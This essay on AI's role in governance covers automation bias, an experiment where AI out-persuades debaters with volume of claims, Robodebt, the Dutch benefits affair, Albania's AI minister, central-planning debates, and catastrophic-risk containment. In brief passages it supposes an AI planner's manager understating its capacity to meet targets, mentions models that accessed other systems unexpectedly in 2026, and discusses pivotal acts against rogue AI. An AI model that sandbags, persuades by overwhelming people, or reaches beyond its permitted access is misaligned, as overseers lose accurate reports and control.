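### Whether people defer to AI

Real people may follow advice even when the evidence is in front of them, unlike the principal in the model, who follows it only when she has nothing better to go on. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI, and made some of the suggestions deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very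 experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 46%, so expertise helped, but they still lost much of their accuracy.

It is less clear that people defer to machines more than to other people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's. In one experiment, they followed advice from either source more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the person concerned. The civil servants did not show this tendency, perhaps because a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made them more alert to it.

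These results suggest that AI can gain real authority without any special power over people. Officials have long relied on experts, but a city's human experts disagree with one another and change jobs. If every department relies on the same AI system, one mistake can affect all of them at once.

### An adviser that argues its case

An adviser can also persuade councillors, changing what they believe they know, so its choice may prevail even when they feel well informed. The share (1 − *E*)*e* would then understate its influence.

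*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who was trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did. It also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and the best could win £1,000. After 43 of them had practised with the same AI in two four-hour sessions, they returned and it still beat them by 4.1 points.

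The AI's advantage seems to have come from the volume of information it provided. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a person, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

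The effect extended to donations. Participants in the last experiment could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the opinions of those who replied had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared. This is reassuring about elections, where voters have months to think again, but less so about a council that signs a 20-year contract two hours after a briefing.

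The participants were paid survey-takers with no colleagues to consult or documents to check, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them. An adviser instructed to inform might have less effect, but if its developer rewards it whenever clients adopt its recommendations, it has much the same task as the AI in the experiments.

### Decisions that officials were supposed to make

Even a simple automated system can take over a decision without being persuasive. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare by taking their annual income from tax records and spreading it evenly over 26 fortnights.

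Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in half of the year and correctly claimed benefits in the other half, when she had no work. The calculation spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have been earning while she claimed. Officials had previously looked into such discrepancies themselves, for example by asking employers. Under Robodebt, the government asked the woman to explain the discrepancy. If she could not find her old payslips, it could treat the average as her real income and demand repayment.

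In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful. The court later said the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

Ignorance only partly explains Robodebt, because some people inside the government knew enough to object. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, and from 2017 members of an appeals tribunal rejected some of the debts for the same reason, but the demands continued. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal always acts on what she knows. A large department may work differently, because the people who know about a problem may be unable to stop the system, and those who could stop it may prefer not to find out.

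The Dutch childcare benefits affair was closer to the case of an AI adviser. The tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to score applications by their risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the system had discriminated by using applicants' nationality as one indicator of risk. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the reviewing officials had to make a decision without being told why a score was high.

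The authorities wrongly treated many thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the government resigned over this in January 2021. The model caused only part of the harm. Officials enforced a rule under which parents could lose a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, and the courts upheld it for years. A more accurate model would not have changed that rule. Still, choosing whom to investigate is a form of power. Officials who examine some families much more closely will find more mistakes among them and may conclude that the scores were right, much as publishing a forecast can help make it true.

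### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government openly promised to transfer decisions to an AI. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a virtual minister for public procurement, to his party's congress. Diella had previously been a chatbot that helped citizens use the government's online services. Decisions on public tenders would move from the ministries to Diella "step by step", according to 444's *Mesterséges intelligenciával generált miniszter került az albán kormányba* (2025), and Rama promised that tenders would become completely free of corruption. Tirana Times reported that the presidential decree appointing Rama also made him directly responsible for Diella.

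Rama has also described a much smaller role for Diella. In an undated remark quoted in El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (February 2026), he said that the government was not delegating the responsibility to govern or to make final decisions, and that Diella would process data and provide answers quickly. On this account, Diella is an adviser. Opposition politicians had asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped somebody commit fraud.

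In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors took action against eight people, including the director and deputy director of the state agency that built and runs Diella (Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025)). Both were put under house arrest. The prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. By mid-August 2026 they had charged the two directors, but nobody had been indicted and the investigation was still open, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The accusations are unproven and do not concern the development of Diella. El País Uruguay's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* found no indication that anyone had used Diella to commit irregularities.

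The case would raise a problem even if every accusation proved false, because ministers who accept an AI's recommendations without checking them may give real authority to the people who write its instructions, supply its data and can change its software. Rama has defended Diella on the grounds that technology has no friends and that Albania is "a country of cousins", but this defence does not cover those people, who do have friends and relatives.

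So far there is little advice from Diella to accept. About a year after Diella's appointment, the head of Albania's procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development". El País Uruguay reported that officials had only just finished drafting the technical specifications.

Accounts differ on when the government plans to start using AI in procurement. The headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, dated 7 October 2026, said the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, promised it would start that autumn. The government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, says she was aiming for autumn of the following year. That account is undated, so she could have meant 2026 or 2027.

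When Rama presented a new procurement model on 17 November 2026, the main work still lay ahead. He said that a second AI system, Gjoni, would "soon" join Diella and that the two would then have much greater control over the process (*After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that work on the new system was only beginning and that AI was to analyse risk and prepare documents. None of these accounts describes a tender that an AI had judged or awarded. Diella had the rank of a minister, but no one has shown that it had real authority over public contracts.

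That could change without another announcement. Dutch officials also received only a risk analysis, and an official who has to approve hundreds of tenders may come to rely on one. Rama promised in November that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand. This is a useful safeguard because they have a strong motive to look for mistakes, but they also need someone independent to complain to.

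### Keeping the decision with the council

A council that wants to keep real authority could ask a second AI, from a different developer, to criticise each recommendation. This works best when the critic can point to a fact that councillors can check, such as a primary school on the proposed detour for lorries. If the two systems only offer conflicting forecasts, an uninformed council has to guess which is right, and may side with the one that makes more claims. Two similar systems, like the copied critics in the power-grid project, may also miss the same problems.

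Published reasons can help even a council that knows very little. In Aghion and Tirole's example, a principal knows that one option would do harm, but not which one. She can refuse to approve anything until the agent discloses information that rules out the harmful option, but she must be able to verify what he discloses. The council could verify a sensor reading or the wording of a contract, but not a forecast of asthma cases ten years from now.

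Longer explanations may also make the problem worse if people respond to the number of claims rather than their accuracy. The council could limit each recommendation to one page, with a source for every claim, and wait a day before voting. The persuasion experiments give some support for these limits, since the AI lost its advantage over expert debaters when its messages were short and slow. But it was still as persuasive as the debaters, who were very persuasive.

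Random checks would let the council estimate how often the advice is wrong. Suppose the AI proposes 400 large changes a year, and officers choose 20 at random and work them out independently. If 10% of the proposals are seriously wrong, there is almost a nine in ten chance that the sample includes at least one of them. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is less than one in five, so this method is poor at finding rare but serious errors. The officers should reach their own answer before they see the AI's, or they may defer to it as the radiologists did. If the question is how much noise to allow on a street, a disagreement does not show that either side is wrong.

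The council also needs to know whether its officers are really checking the AI's recommendations. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by how often a boss overrules her subordinates, but warn that this count can mislead, because a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. The council could get better evidence by adding a few deliberately faulty recommendations to the officers' usual work, and cancelling any approved ones before they took effect. If the officers approved nine out of ten of these, their approval would be little evidence that they had checked a recommendation. Aghion and Tirole also suggest looking at whom people try to influence. If haulage firms stopped lobbying councillors and began lobbying the AI's supplier, it would probably be because the AI was now making the decisions.

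Finally, the council could require people to make some decisions without AI. Officers might set the lorry charges themselves for one week in every eight, so that they can still do the work and recognise a bad recommendation. Residents might breathe slightly dirtier air during those weeks. That may be acceptable for lorry charges, but ignoring a reliable flood warning for practice would be indefensible. For floods, staff could make their own forecast alongside the AI's and compare the two afterwards. For a decision such as closing the factory, councillors could debate and record a provisional vote before they read the AI's advice, then explain any change of mind. Such rules are hard to enforce, because an official can consult a chatbot at home.

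Practice is of little use to officials who cannot act on what they find. Several people in the Australian government saw what was wrong with Robodebt years before it ended. An officer who believes a lorry charge is mistaken should therefore be able to suspend it, without first proving that the AI was wrong, until someone outside her department has reviewed it.

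## Whether a central AI planner could know enough

An officer who suspends a lorry charge may know something the AI does not, for example that a burst water main has closed the detour. Critics of central planning have argued since 1920 that an economy depends on so much knowledge of this kind that no single authority could direct it well. If they are right, an AI that ran an economy would waste much of what people produce, however good its aims. But the critics were writing about socialist governments, and some economists now think AI removes much of the difficulty.

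### The dispute over socialist planning

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920) asked how a socialist state would decide whether to build a railway. The railway would save coal and labour on transport, but building it would use up iron, machines and other labour. A private company would compare the two in money. In the state Mises imagined, people could still swap consumer goods such as cigars, but the state owned every mine and factory, so nobody bought or sold iron and it had no price. Officials would know how many tonnes of iron the railway needed, but not whether the iron would do more good elsewhere, so they would be "groping in the dark" when they decided whether to build it.

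Mathematicians later found a way to calculate the missing prices. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich devised linear programming, a method for finding the plan that gets the most value out of limited resources. According to *Programming the USSR*, he imagined applying it to the whole national economy. Suppose a planner has 100 tonnes of steel. A bus takes 10 tonnes and is worth 30 points, and a tram takes 20 tonnes and is worth 50. The best plan is to make ten buses. Another 10 tonnes would allow one more bus, so each extra tonne is worth 3 points, which is the "shadow price" of steel. At that price, a tram would use 60 points' worth of steel to produce 50, so the planner should not make any. The planner can calculate this price without anyone selling steel, but must already know what buses and trams are worth, how much steel each needs and how much steel there is.

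The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way to find prices without collecting all these facts first. Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* describes his "market socialism" of 1936 and 1937, in which the government would own the major industries and a central planning board would set prices. Managers would treat the prices as fixed, produce as cheaply as they could, and expand until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would raise the price of steel if it ran short and lower it if it piled up. In an essay published in 1967, two years after his death, Lange wrote that his answer had become much simpler, because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age, though he accepted that some problems might be too large for any computer.

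Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, thought the equations did not address the main problem. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the facts a planner needs never exist in one place. A shipper earns his living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing about opportunities that last only a few days. Official statistics omit such details because they lump together goods that differ in location and quality.

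Prices let people act on facts they don't know. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and tin users economise, although few of them know about the mine. *The Unjustified Shift in the Debate Toward Statics* (2014), by the economist Jesús Huerta de Soto, argues that economists who took the facts as given wrongly treated the whole problem as algebra.

Besides calculating, an AI planner would therefore have to gather the facts its calculations depend on and get honest answers from people who might gain by lying.

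### Calculating the plan

The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated the size of the calculation in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). Let *n* be the number of quantities the planner has to choose, *m* the number of constraints, such as the supply of steel, and ε the error it will tolerate. With the best general methods Shalizi knew of, the number of steps is at most proportional to

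(*m* + *n*)¹·⁵ × *n*² × log(1/ε).

If the number of constraints grows in line with the number of quantities, the work grows as *n*³·⁵.

The Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumes that a computer could plan for 12 million quantities in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow until a lorry or train brings it there, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With only 1,000 locations, there are 12 billion quantities to plan. The work grows with the 3.5th power of the number of quantities, so planning for 1,000 times as many takes about 32 billion times as long, or about 1,000 years.

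Accepting a rougher plan hardly helps, because the computing time depends only on the logarithm of the allowed error. Allowing an error of 0.1 instead of 0.01 would halve the time, to 500 years. With the error kept at 0.01, a computer 1,000 times faster would still need a year. Computing speed would have to double about 35 times to bring the time back to one second, which Shalizi thought would take half a century at the historical rate.

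Better methods can help as much as better machines. The mathematician Martin Grötschel observed that one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, which is 43 million times faster. A gain of that size would cut Shalizi's 1,000 years to about 12 minutes. Another such gain isn't guaranteed, but it would be unwise to rule one out, especially if AI speeds up the search for better methods.

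The formula also gives a limit for the hardest cases, and a real economy might be easier to plan. If the 1,000 locations had no effect on one another, a computer could plan each in a second, but they compete for workers, trains and steel. A planner could ignore some of these links and give each region its own computer, but the computers would then have to coordinate. Shalizi points out that each computer would be much like a firm, and that prices are one way to make each one take account of the others.

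Fixed costs make the problem harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway whether it carries ten passengers or 200, and no general method can reliably find the best plan when such costs are common. Markets don't find it in these conditions either, so an AI planner would only have to do better than a market, which is a lower standard than the one in the formula.

In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi describes the difficulty as one of scale rather than principle. Advanced AI might therefore overcome it, but an economy full of AI would probably also have many more products and decisions to plan.

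### Collecting what people know

Many of the facts on Hayek's list are now in databases. A booking system records which ships are half empty, and an AI can keep a separate entry for every coat instead of lumping coats together. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI is making much more local knowledge "codifiable", meaning that people can write it down and send it elsewhere. AI can read old paper records, learn skilled workers' habits from transcripts of their work, and find patterns that no person had noticed.

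Their examples include Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters began in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. From 1987, Walmart linked all its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Walmart's sales data may now be a more accurate guide to which customers love peppermint ice cream than a local shopkeeper, who on the old view should know best.

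These companies are weaker evidence for planning a whole economy. Walmart buys from suppliers and sells to customers at market prices, so its managers can tell whether a decision made money. Mises made the same point about the state-owned firms of his day, which could keep proper accounts because they operated within a market. An AI that took over the entire economy would have no outside prices to learn from. It could start with the old ones, but they would become less useful as tastes, technology and supplies changed.

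An AI could also ask people what they want, in far more detail than any census. But people don't always mention what matters. In Anthropic's trading experiment, for example, an agent bought a man a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Better interviews and access to his household records would have prevented that mistake, but would have given him less privacy.

An AI planner could not learn everything it needs from interviews, because some knowledge does not exist until people make real choices. A resident may sincerely say she would pay £50 a month for a quieter street, then choose the noisier flat when she sees both rents. A baker finds out whether a town wants rye bread by baking some and risking the cost of the flour. Hayek called for economists to explain how people constantly communicate and acquire knowledge, and much of this happens while they are buying and selling. An AI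 could also bake experimental loaves, and perhaps test more recipes than a hundred bakers, but it would learn from them only if customers could refuse the bread and spend their money on something else.

In the early 1970s, Chile tried to collect local knowledge electronically through Project Cybersyn. President Salvador Allende's government was nationalising firms and hired the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help it run them. Factories sent figures on output, materials and absent workers by telex to a computer in Santiago, which checked them for unusual changes. Under Beer's design, a warning went first to the factory, and went to a higher level only if the factory didn't solve the problem in time. When lorry owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find lorries that were still running and send them where goods were short. These were the kind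 of passing, local facts that Hayek had in mind, and the centre could use them because people on the spot sent them in. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before it was complete, so it never tested whether a computer could plan Chile's economy.

### Who should own the café

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use an economic model to work out when codified knowledge would favour central control. Suppose a chain has two cafés, and each manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes. If only the manager can hold that knowledge, she should own her café and its ovens, because headquarters could do little with the ovens without her. Ownership would also let her earn something from her knowledge even if she fell out with the chain, so she would have more reason to acquire it.

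If AI can record what the manager knows, headquarters can own the ovens and the knowledge together, and coordinate the two cafés. Let λ be the number of times more valuable an extra bit of effort becomes when headquarters runs both cafés jointly. Let α be the fraction of her own effort's value that a manager could still obtain working alone. Central ownership is then certainly better if

λ > 1 + 3α.

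If α is 0.2, for example, central ownership is guaranteed to be better in the model only when coordination makes effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. Below this threshold, it can still be better but isn't necessarily.

Headquarters may not be able to handle information from every café. If it can handle *K* of *N* similar cafés, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

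With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, central control requires λ above about 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 cafés, but only above about 1.2 if it can handle all 100. In the model, AI therefore favours central control in two ways, by making knowledge transferable and by raising *K*, the number of cafés headquarters can handle. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

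Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in American retail, where the four largest firms' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Most of that increase came before modern AI and may have other causes, and a large firm can still give its managers much freedom. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not continue. They also list cases in which local decisions should remain better, such as rare situations with little data, unusual tastes, and decisions that cannot wait for a signal from far away, but they expect these cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

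In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb replies that knowledge can also move from the centre to local businesses. Staff at a café chain's headquarters often know more than its café managers about marketing and supply chains, while much of the local work already follows a manual. A café owner with a good AI could forecast demand and manage stock herself, and might not need the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it on an innovation challenge. Which effect is larger will depend partly on whether small firms can get AI about as good as what large firms use.

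Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one organisation supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. He is right to be cautious, because the café chain in the model still buys flour and sells coffee in a wider economy, and the model does not show how headquarters would value either without a market for them.

cpwalker, in *Context Engineering*, a recent defence of Hayek, accepts that AI can process anything but holds that the hard part is deciding what it needs to know. A café's AI might have every sale on record and still order too much food for September because nobody told it that the school next door was closing. A more capable AI would think to ask about the school, but it could not ask about everything. The manager hears the news at the counter without anyone deciding that it is relevant.

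### Why people would tell the planner the truth

People may withhold information that a planner needs. Suppose a bus factory can make 100 buses a year, and the planner sets its target at whatever the manager reports. The manager gets a bonus for meeting the target. If he reports 80, he gets the bonus with less work and has spare capacity if steel arrives late. If every manager does this, the economy loses a fifth of what it could produce. Shalizi says there is no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to planners. Hayek raised a similar objection to Lange's scheme in 1940. He argued that the board would need an enormous bureaucracy to check the managers' figures and find out whether they could have produced the same goods more cheaply.

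AI could do much of this checking without the bureaucracy. It could meter the factory's electricity, watch the production line and compare the results with those of similar factories, so the manager would find it much harder to hide 20 buses. An idea he keeps to himself is harder to detect. If he thinks of a way to make 120 buses with the same machines, he has little reason to mention it when his only reward is a higher target next year. The planner could promise him a share of the gain, but he would have to trust a planner nobody can overrule to keep its promise.

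An AI could also replace the manager, which would remove his reasons for lying. But if the planner rewarded that AI for meeting targets, it could learn to understate its capacity too, and the planner would need other systems to detect this. The planner would also still depend on people to say what they want, and a resident who loses nothing by exaggerating how much she hates noise has a reason to exaggerate.

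Unlike the homeowners' bargaining club, a ruling AI could force everyone to take part, which would give it one advantage here. When participation is compulsory, economists know of payment rules that, at least in simple cases, give people a reason to be honest and make every worthwhile deal happen without outside money. But some people would end up worse off than if the planner had left them alone, and they could not refuse.

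### Planning with prices and without them

The knowledge argument does not show that an AI could never plan an economy. Salerno, a follower of Mises, makes a stronger claim in *Why a Socialist Economy is “Impossible”*, that a planned economy without private ownership is literally impossible, not just less efficient or short of local knowledge. The bus and tram example counts against this, because a planner with the right facts can calculate what steel is worth without a market in steel. How well it could plan would then depend on how good its facts were, and AI can improve them.

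The argument is much stronger against a planner that works only with tonnes and hours. Hayek observed that even a single mind that knew everything about a small economy would have to give each resource a number reflecting its value in other uses. Shadow prices are numbers of this kind, so a more intelligent planner would still need prices, though it could calculate some of them instead of observing them in a market.

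Calculated prices depend on the values assigned to goods, and somebody has to decide, for example, that a bus is worth 30 points and a tram 50. Citizens could debate and vote on broad goals, such as more public transport and fewer cars, but not on 12 billion quantities, so the planner would have to fill in the rest. Shalizi points out that these details express values just as much as the broad goals do. In a market, people choose for themselves, so no vote is needed, but those with more money have more influence.

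An AI planner would therefore do best to let people buy and refuse goods, try out new products and keep part of what those products earn. It might still correct prices that leave out a harm, as the charge on diesel lorries does, or set taxes, as the planner in *The AI Economist* did. This would be closer to what governments already do in market economies than to directing every factory.

An economy based on bargaining could still be ruled by an AI. Thompson's zinc-loving superintelligence doesn't need to know how to run a mine, because it can leave production to people and tax what they produce. Hayek's argument supports bargaining rather than central planning, as Krier says, but an AI could let every haulier and resident bargain freely over the use of a street while keeping the power to change the rules, raise the taxes or take the street away.

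## Whether catastrophic risks can be contained without an AI ruler

Hayek's argument is weak against an AI with only one job, such as stopping anyone from releasing an engineered pathogen. The AI would need to know a lot about laboratories, but not about the supply of everyday goods such as bread. Mistakes also matter more here, because nobody can reverse a pandemic that has killed a billion people, whereas a council that sets the wrong charge for lorries can change it next month. People can't sensibly put a price on such a danger or accept it by majority vote, so it is the best reason for wanting a ruler.

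### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back. Nuclear weapons were grey rather than black because a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and some people would have destroyed cities.

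Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

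He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Bostrom's example | How the disaster happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | A few malicious people use a weapon that almost anyone can make |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful states have strong reasons to attack first |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Millions of people each do slight damage because it benefits them |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | A physics experiment that seemed safe destroys the planet |

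Bostrom thinks states could contain type 1 risks only by watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. Types 2a and 2b call for a global institution that can make states comply. Some dangers call for both, because one state that refused to police its laboratories could start a global pandemic. More caution could help with type 0, provided less careful people did not then run the same experiment.

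### How small chances add up

Suppose that each actor able to cause a catastrophe has a probability *p* of doing so in a given year, and that one success is enough. If there are *N* such actors and they act independently, the probability that at least one of them does it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction and could not be deterred. If *p* is one in a million per year, the results are as follows:

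| Actors able to do it | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 99.995% |

With a million capable actors, about ten would try to cause a catastrophe over ten years. If police stopped 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds would still be 9.5%. To reduce it to 1%, they would have to stop 99.9%. The real risk could be higher, since one attack may inspire others.

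Reducing the number of capable actors from a million to 10,000 has the same effect as stopping 99% of attempts. Bostrom suggests doing this in biology by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a DNA synthesis machine. This would require no ruler and no surveillance of ordinary people, but it would work only while an attack needs something scarce.

These figures are illustrative, and the economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way. In a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has not seen a data series showing that small groups can do increasing damage with guns, germs or hacking. He also worries that reasoning from extreme cases leads to bad policy. His objections are a good reason not to build the most intrusive defences based on a thought experiment. The lack of a past trend is less reassuring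 about the future, because a single discovery could suddenly raise the number of capable actors from 100 to a million.

### What very effective policing would involve

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what each person is doing and sends suspicious footage to human officers, who can question the wearer or call the police. He estimates that at $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of global output. He expects that if an easily made weapon had destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, that would mean about 800,000 innocent prisoners worldwide.

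The AI in this system is formally a tool, because officers make the decisions. But they would see only what it selected, much like the Dutch officials who received unexplained risk scores. Whoever ran the system would have power over everyone else, and Bostrom acknowledges that the system could protect despots from rebellion. He argues only that the hypothesis is one reason to want these powers, without judging whether it outweighs the reasons against them.

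He does argue that waiting for a clear threat may be too late. A blogger might explain how to turn a newly published result into a weapon, leaving hours or days to respond, while a surveillance system takes years to build. Governments could build one in advance and barely use it, but a later government might use it fully.

Speed is the best argument for giving an AI final authority, because no legislature can act within hours. However, this argument supports a limited emergency power better than general rule. For example, a legislature could authorise an AI to suspend all DNA orders for 48 hours, but require human approval for a longer suspension.

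### Leaving the danger to the state

Krier excludes engineered pathogens from his bargaining scheme and regards protection from them as the state's most important job. The state would also decide what agents may never do, so an agent could not help its user obtain materials for a biological weapon, however much the user offered to pay. He adds that the technology behind the agents could help governments coordinate quickly in an emergency.

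The power required here is ordinary police power, which roughly 190 governments already hold. Voters and courts can restrain at least some of them, but relying on so many governments is a weakness when one failure could be catastrophic. If each of 190 states had a 1% chance of letting a fatal attack through over ten years, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 85%. Krier's division of labour also barely addresses dangers that come from states themselves. He wants a much leaner state too, which would be hard to combine with policing that stops 99.9% of attempts.

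### Many institutions in place of one actor

Critch accepts that the world may need to change course sharply, but objects to one laboratory or AI system doing this alone through a pivotal act. In his example, the internet becomes far more secure, and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if companies designed the devices and states installed them in their own territories.

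He thinks a process would be safer because it could happen piece by piece. A laboratory known to be planning to destroy its rivals' chips would frighten those rivals into racing to act first. It would also have to hire people willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its chief executive might reasonably fear what those people would do next.

Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounds mild only because it is vague. He asked who would monitor every computer, what would happen to countries that refused, and who would control the weapons used against them. These are fair questions. If one headquarters could trigger every device, whoever controlled it would have nearly a singleton's power. If each government controlled the devices on its own territory, no one would have that power, but a government could shelter a dangerous AI by leaving its devices off. Critch's process therefore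 spreads the power to disable machines among many institutions, but it then depends on nearly all of them. Each institution that has to agree may also delay careful developers while careless ones carry on.

### Checking on a rival without seeing its secrets

Drexler hopes AI will make it easier for rivals to verify each other's promises. Suppose two states agree not to train any model above a certain size, but neither will let foreigners read its research. Each could let an AI inspector examine the records inside its data centres and report only whether a training run had exceeded the limit. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* lists tools for controlling what such a system reveals, including automatic redaction, query limits, fixed periods of access and a requirement that several parties approve a request. Drexler calls this controlled disclosure "structured transparency".

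Both states would need to trust the inspector, and it could not examine a data centre that nobody had declared. Inspections would also have to be frequent enough to leave time to respond. Monthly inspections would be enough if a secret project needed six months to gain a decisive lead, but they might not be if AI sped up the research so that it took three weeks.

The states keep all the power in this arrangement. Each can respond to cheating by resuming its own work, but no one can force either to stop. The threat of resuming may be enough to prevent a race between two states that would both rather avoid one. It would do little to deter a lone attacker, who has nothing to lose from a renewed race.

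Drexler therefore also relies on defence. He expects AI to let states quickly build enough defensive systems to make attacking pointless, and verify that each other's systems are defensive. Bostrom warns that attackers may permanently keep the advantage with some technologies. Nobody knows yet which of them is right about engineered pathogens, and the answer matters more to this dispute than the details of the inspections.

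They also disagree about timing. Drexler thinks governments could start cooperating late, using plans that analysts prepared while official policy was still competitive. Bostrom points out that international agreements can take decades, and that a state may change its mind while others are still negotiating. Prepared plans would save some of that time, but states would still have to train inspectors and install their equipment before a crisis.

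### What companies and governments had agreed by December 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in the development of advanced AI. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. President Trump supported continued development and said the United States could not let China take the lead. The rivals who endorsed a slowdown share the wish for one, but it would still be risky for anyone to slow down first.

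Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

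CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists deadlines that officials and companies set on 3 December. By 31 December, each company would hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and the companies would announce how they planned to stop models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways, as some models had done that summer. By 31 January 2027, the companies would have minimum internal standards and would "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance.

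These deadlines make the accord easier to judge. An auditor can discover things that a developer would rather not publish, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the accord does not legally require it to act on the findings. The developer therefore still decides whether to stop a dangerous model.

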